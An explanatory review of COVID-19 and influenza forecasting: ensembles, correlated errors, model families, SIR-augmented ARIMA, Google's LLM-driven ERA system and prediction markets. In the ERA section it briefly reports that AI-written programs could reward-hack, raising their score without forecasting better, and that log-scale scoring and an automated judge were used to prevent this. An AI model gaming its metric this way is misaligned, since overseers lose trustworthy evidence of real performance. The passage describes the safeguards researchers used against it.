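The hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1 were the only entries that did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory they covered. Combining forecasts helps most when the models err in opposite directions. If 1,050 cases occur and two models forecast 1,300 and 900, their errors are 250 and 150, but the average forecast of 1,100 is off by only 50. If the second model had forecast 1,200, both forecasts would have been too high, and the average would have been off by 200, halfway between the two models' errors.

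The same reasoning extends to many models. Suppose N models have no consistent bias, each has a typical error of e, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their forecasts then has a typical error of

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The table applies this to models that are each 5% better than persistence, so that e is 0.95 times persistence's error.

| Correlation between errors | Average of 5 models | Average of 28 models |
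|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

With a correlation of 0.6, going from 5 models to 28 improves the forecast very little. Five models with a correlation of 0.3 do better than 28 with a correlation of 0.6.

In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) estimated the correlation between models' errors in one-week case forecasts from the US hub, which averaged about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups by similarity, the average within groups was 0.82. They conclude that the hub contained a few families of models rather than dozens of independent ones. Their correlations use errors in raw case counts, so the very large errors during the Omicron wave probably affect them strongly. Sorting models by similarity also raises the within-group average, whatever the data.

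Their illustration of the ideal case is too optimistic because it divides the error by the number of models, which would give 28 independent models a relative error of 0.03. Independent errors shrink only with the square root of that number, which gives the 0.18 in the table. Their main argument, that correlation removes most of the benefit, doesn't depend on this calculation.

For deaths, they cite a relative error of 0.87 for the median model in the US hub, 0.67 for the best and 0.66 for the ensemble. Putting 0.87 and a correlation of 0.6 into the formula gives 0.68, close to the ensemble's result, although the correlation comes from cases and the errors from deaths. The ensemble's error was only 1% lower than the best single model's, but nobody knew in advance which model would be best. A health department that picked a typical model would have had an error about a third larger than the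 ensemble's.

An ensemble cannot remove an error that its members share. If they all miss the start of a surge, so does their median. Taking the median at each quantile also does little to widen intervals that are too narrow. Suppose five models forecast 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 cases, each with an interval of plus or minus 100. The ensemble's interval is 900–1,100, as narrow as each model's, even though their forecasts differ by up to 400 cases.

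From February 2021, the US hub tried giving better models more weight, but the weighted version did no better than the simple median. Lopez and colleagues suggest this was because the hub had too little history to learn the weights from and the set of teams kept changing.

Ensembles have done well in other hubs too. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that the CDC's influenza ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) reports that the ensemble in a newer European hub for respiratory illness beat both the baseline and the individual models in most of 26 countries. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), which runs that hub, lists very different contributing models, including a statistical model that tracks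 the recent trend with a Kalman filter, and Chronos-2, a neural network trained on many kinds of time series.

There are exceptions. In *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* (2023), two individual models, COVIDNearTerm and LEMMA, consistently beat the ensemble. COVIDNearTerm is autoregressive and LEMMA is compartmental, so this result doesn't favour either type of model.

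### Model types in the European hub

*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (2025) compares families of models directly, which the US evaluation could not do. It uses 181,851 forecasts of cases and deaths that 47 models in the European hub made between March 2021 and March 2023. The researchers sorted the models into five types: agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical and other.

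They took logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before calculating the WIS, so a forecast of half the actual number is penalized equally whether cases are few or many. In a doctoral thesis, Bosse (2024) argues for this approach on the grounds that infections grow by multiplication, so the log score measures how well a model predicted the growth rate. Bracher and colleagues argue for giving larger errors more weight, which is a reason not to take logarithms. In the European hub, taking logarithms changed the ranking of forecasters.

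The raw average scores differed between model types, but they could be misleading if some types had harder forecasting tasks. Suppose mechanistic and statistical models are equally good, with an average score of 0.1 in calm weeks and 0.5 during surges. If 80% of the statistical forecasts but only half of the mechanistic ones are for calm weeks, the overall averages are 0.18 for the statistical models and 0.30 for the mechanistic ones. The mechanistic models look two-thirds worse only because a larger share of their forecasts are for surges.

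To correct for this, the researchers fitted a regression to the scores that estimates separate effects for the country and date, the state of the epidemic, the horizon, the individual model and the model type. In the example, it would estimate a surge effect of 0.4 and no effect of model type. In the real data, there was little systematic difference between model types after the adjustment.

This is the most direct evidence on whether mechanistic or statistical models forecast COVID-19 better, and it agrees with the smaller German and Polish comparison. It found little difference between the types, but this does not show that they are equal. Although there were many forecasts, a comparison of types depends mainly on the number of models, and 47 models in five types is fewer than ten per type on average. Some models were also not independent of each other.

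The researchers acknowledge that their adjustment for difficulty was probably incomplete. For example, if one type of model was especially good at the start of surges but poor afterwards, a single average effect for that type would hide that difference. The categories are also so broad that "statistical" can cover both a persistence forecast and a VAR with 200 coefficients, so the result can't show whether VAR beats ARIMA. Much variation between individual models remained unexplained.

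Models for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, though the researchers describe the signal as weak. Local knowledge might explain the difference, since a team that follows one country is more likely to notice a reporting backlog or a new rule.

### From cases to hospital admissions

The US hub now forecasts hospital admissions and emergency department visits, according to CDC's *CFA's Insights for Respiratory Virus Season*. Case counts had become harder to interpret. As Lopez and colleagues note, states changed their definitions of a case, and many people began testing at home. If half the people who would once have had a laboratory test test at home instead, reported cases can fall by half with no change in infections. Admissions depend less on who chooses to be tested, and hospitals have to plan for them.

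Other data can also give some early warning of admissions and deaths, but routine surveillance data had no such signal for cases. This may be one reason US death forecasts, which could use case counts, did better against the baseline than case forecasts did.

For the 2024/25 season, teams forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* names three of the best individual entries, each from a different model family.

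UMass-ar6_pooled is an autoregression that predicts a state's admissions from those of the previous six weeks, using the same coefficients for every state. It is therefore closely related to ARIMA and to McDonald and colleagues' model without signals.

UMass-gbqr uses gradient boosting, a machine learning method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. The model repeats this process for every quantile of the forecast.

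CEPH-Rtrend_covid uses a renewal equation, which calculates new infections from earlier ones:

new infections(t) = R_t × [w₁ × infections(t−1) + w₂ × infections(t−2) + …]

The weights, w, add up to 1 and describe how long people take to pass on the infection. If R_t is 1.2, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the past two weeks had 500 and 400 infections, the forecast is 1.2 × (350 + 120) = 564. The SIR model is a special case in which the weights shrink exponentially with time. The equation resembles an autoregression, except that the weights come from knowledge of the disease and only R_t changes from week to week.

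### Adding an SIR term to ARIMA

The families can also be combined inside one model. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, start with an ordinary statistical forecast, ŷ, and shrink it:

new forecast = ŷ × e^(−θ × sum of forecasts up to that week)

The exponential term comes from the SIR equations, where it represents susceptible people running out. Suppose ARIMA forecasts 100, 150, 225 and 338 admissions over the next four weeks and θ is 0.0005. The running totals are 100, 250, 475 and 813, and the adjusted forecasts are 95, 132, 177 and 225. Weekly growth of 50% slows to 27% by the last week. Small forecasts hardly change, because their running total stays small.

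The model chooses θ by checking which value would have improved its earlier forecasts. Until growth in the first wave begins to slow, θ is zero and the method does nothing. For automatically selected ARIMA models of US hospital admissions, it reduced the mean absolute error by:

| Disease | All dates | Largest wave | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
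| Influenza | 17.6% | 23.9% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

The method improved the US hub's COVID-19 ensemble forecasts by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks. The ensemble evidently still tended to forecast too much growth near a peak, even though it already contained SIR-type models.

The improvement doesn't prove that immunity ended the waves. The sum covers only the forecast weeks, so it leaves out earlier infections. The model captures a pattern that fast growth tends not to last, which would be equally true if people had become more careful. Gibson and colleagues also ran the tests on past data, and the benefit for COVID-19 shrank over the three years.

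### Forecasting programs written by an AI system

Google researchers have automated the search for better combinations. Their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), uses a large language model to write a forecasting program in Python, runs the program on past data and calculates its WIS. The language model then rewrites the program to lower the score. ERA keeps every version and can revise any of them, usually one that scored well or has had few revisions. Scores typically stop improving after 300 to 1,000 versions.

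In a retrospective test on the 2024/25 season, ERA chose a program for each forecast period according to its performance over the previous six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the hub's official ensemble. That 10% advantage may be partly because ERA used admissions as they stood on 1 May 2025, after many revisions, whereas the teams in the ensemble had only the figures available each week. In McDonald and colleagues' study of cases, using revised data in the same way improved forecasts one week ahead by at least 8%.

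The researchers also used ERA to rebuild eight of the hub's models from their short public descriptions. Six of the new versions scored better than the originals. The two that did worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used.

ERA then combined these models in pairs. A language model summarized the main idea of each model, and ERA wrote a program that used both ideas. Of the 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the models they combined. One joined the renewal-equation model to the pooled autoregression, so it modeled transmission and still responded quickly to recent data. Another joined gradient boosting to a model of the average seasonal pattern, so the boosting only had to learn short-term departures from that pattern. The seasonal model and the pooled autoregression appeared most often in the successful hybrids.

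Fourteen of ERA's strategies beat the official ensemble, and ten of those were hybrids. This part of the test covered only three forecast dates. With 52 places and four horizons, each strategy made 624 forecasts, but they all came from nearly the same moment in the epidemic, so the 14 could easily have ranked differently a month later.

Real-time results from the following season are much stronger evidence, because the forecasts could not have used later revisions to the data. Google began submitting weekly influenza forecasts to the CDC in November 2025 and soon added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), according to Google Research. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that an ensemble of the AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles. In *Empirical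 Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) show that it ranked first for all three viruses on average over the season. The CDC's influenza ensemble included Google's entry, according to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*. If anything, this overlap would have made the two ensembles' influenza forecasts more alike.

The RSV result is notable because there was little past data to learn from. Martinson and colleagues found that scoring the system's programs on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without forecasting better. They also used an automated judge to check that each program still followed the theory it was supposed to implement. Otherwise, a program that started as an SEIR model could become something else over hundreds of revisions, and its success would not be evidence about SEIR models.

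### Prediction markets

Prediction markets are another way to combine opinions. Besides the measles markets, where ARIMA did better, Dudley and Magdaleno studied 16 Polymarket markets on the cumulative US influenza hospitalization rate between January and May 2026. The market prices ranked in the bottom quarter of FluSight entries, and the FluSight ensemble did better on every score.

A poor forecast can still improve an ensemble if its errors differ enough from the ensemble's. Dudley and Magdaleno tested this by mixing the market's probabilities with the ensemble's in various proportions. On two of the three scores, the best mixture gave the market no weight. On the third, it gave the market 18% and improved the score by only 0.6%, even though they chose the weight using the same 16 outcomes they scored it on.

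Some prices were clearly wrong. In the first market, traders put almost 8% of the probability on values below the latest published figure, even though a cumulative rate can't fall. Dudley and Magdaleno argue that their method favoured the market, because they averaged its score over the whole time it was open, including late prices that reflected newer data than the ensemble used. But the average also includes early prices, set when traders may have known less than the FluSight teams, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

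Low trading volume may explain much of the result. The influenza markets attracted about $15,000 to $25,000 in a typical week, so a well-informed trader had little to gain from correcting a bad price. By comparison, trading on the 2024 US presidential election totaled roughly $3.7 billion.
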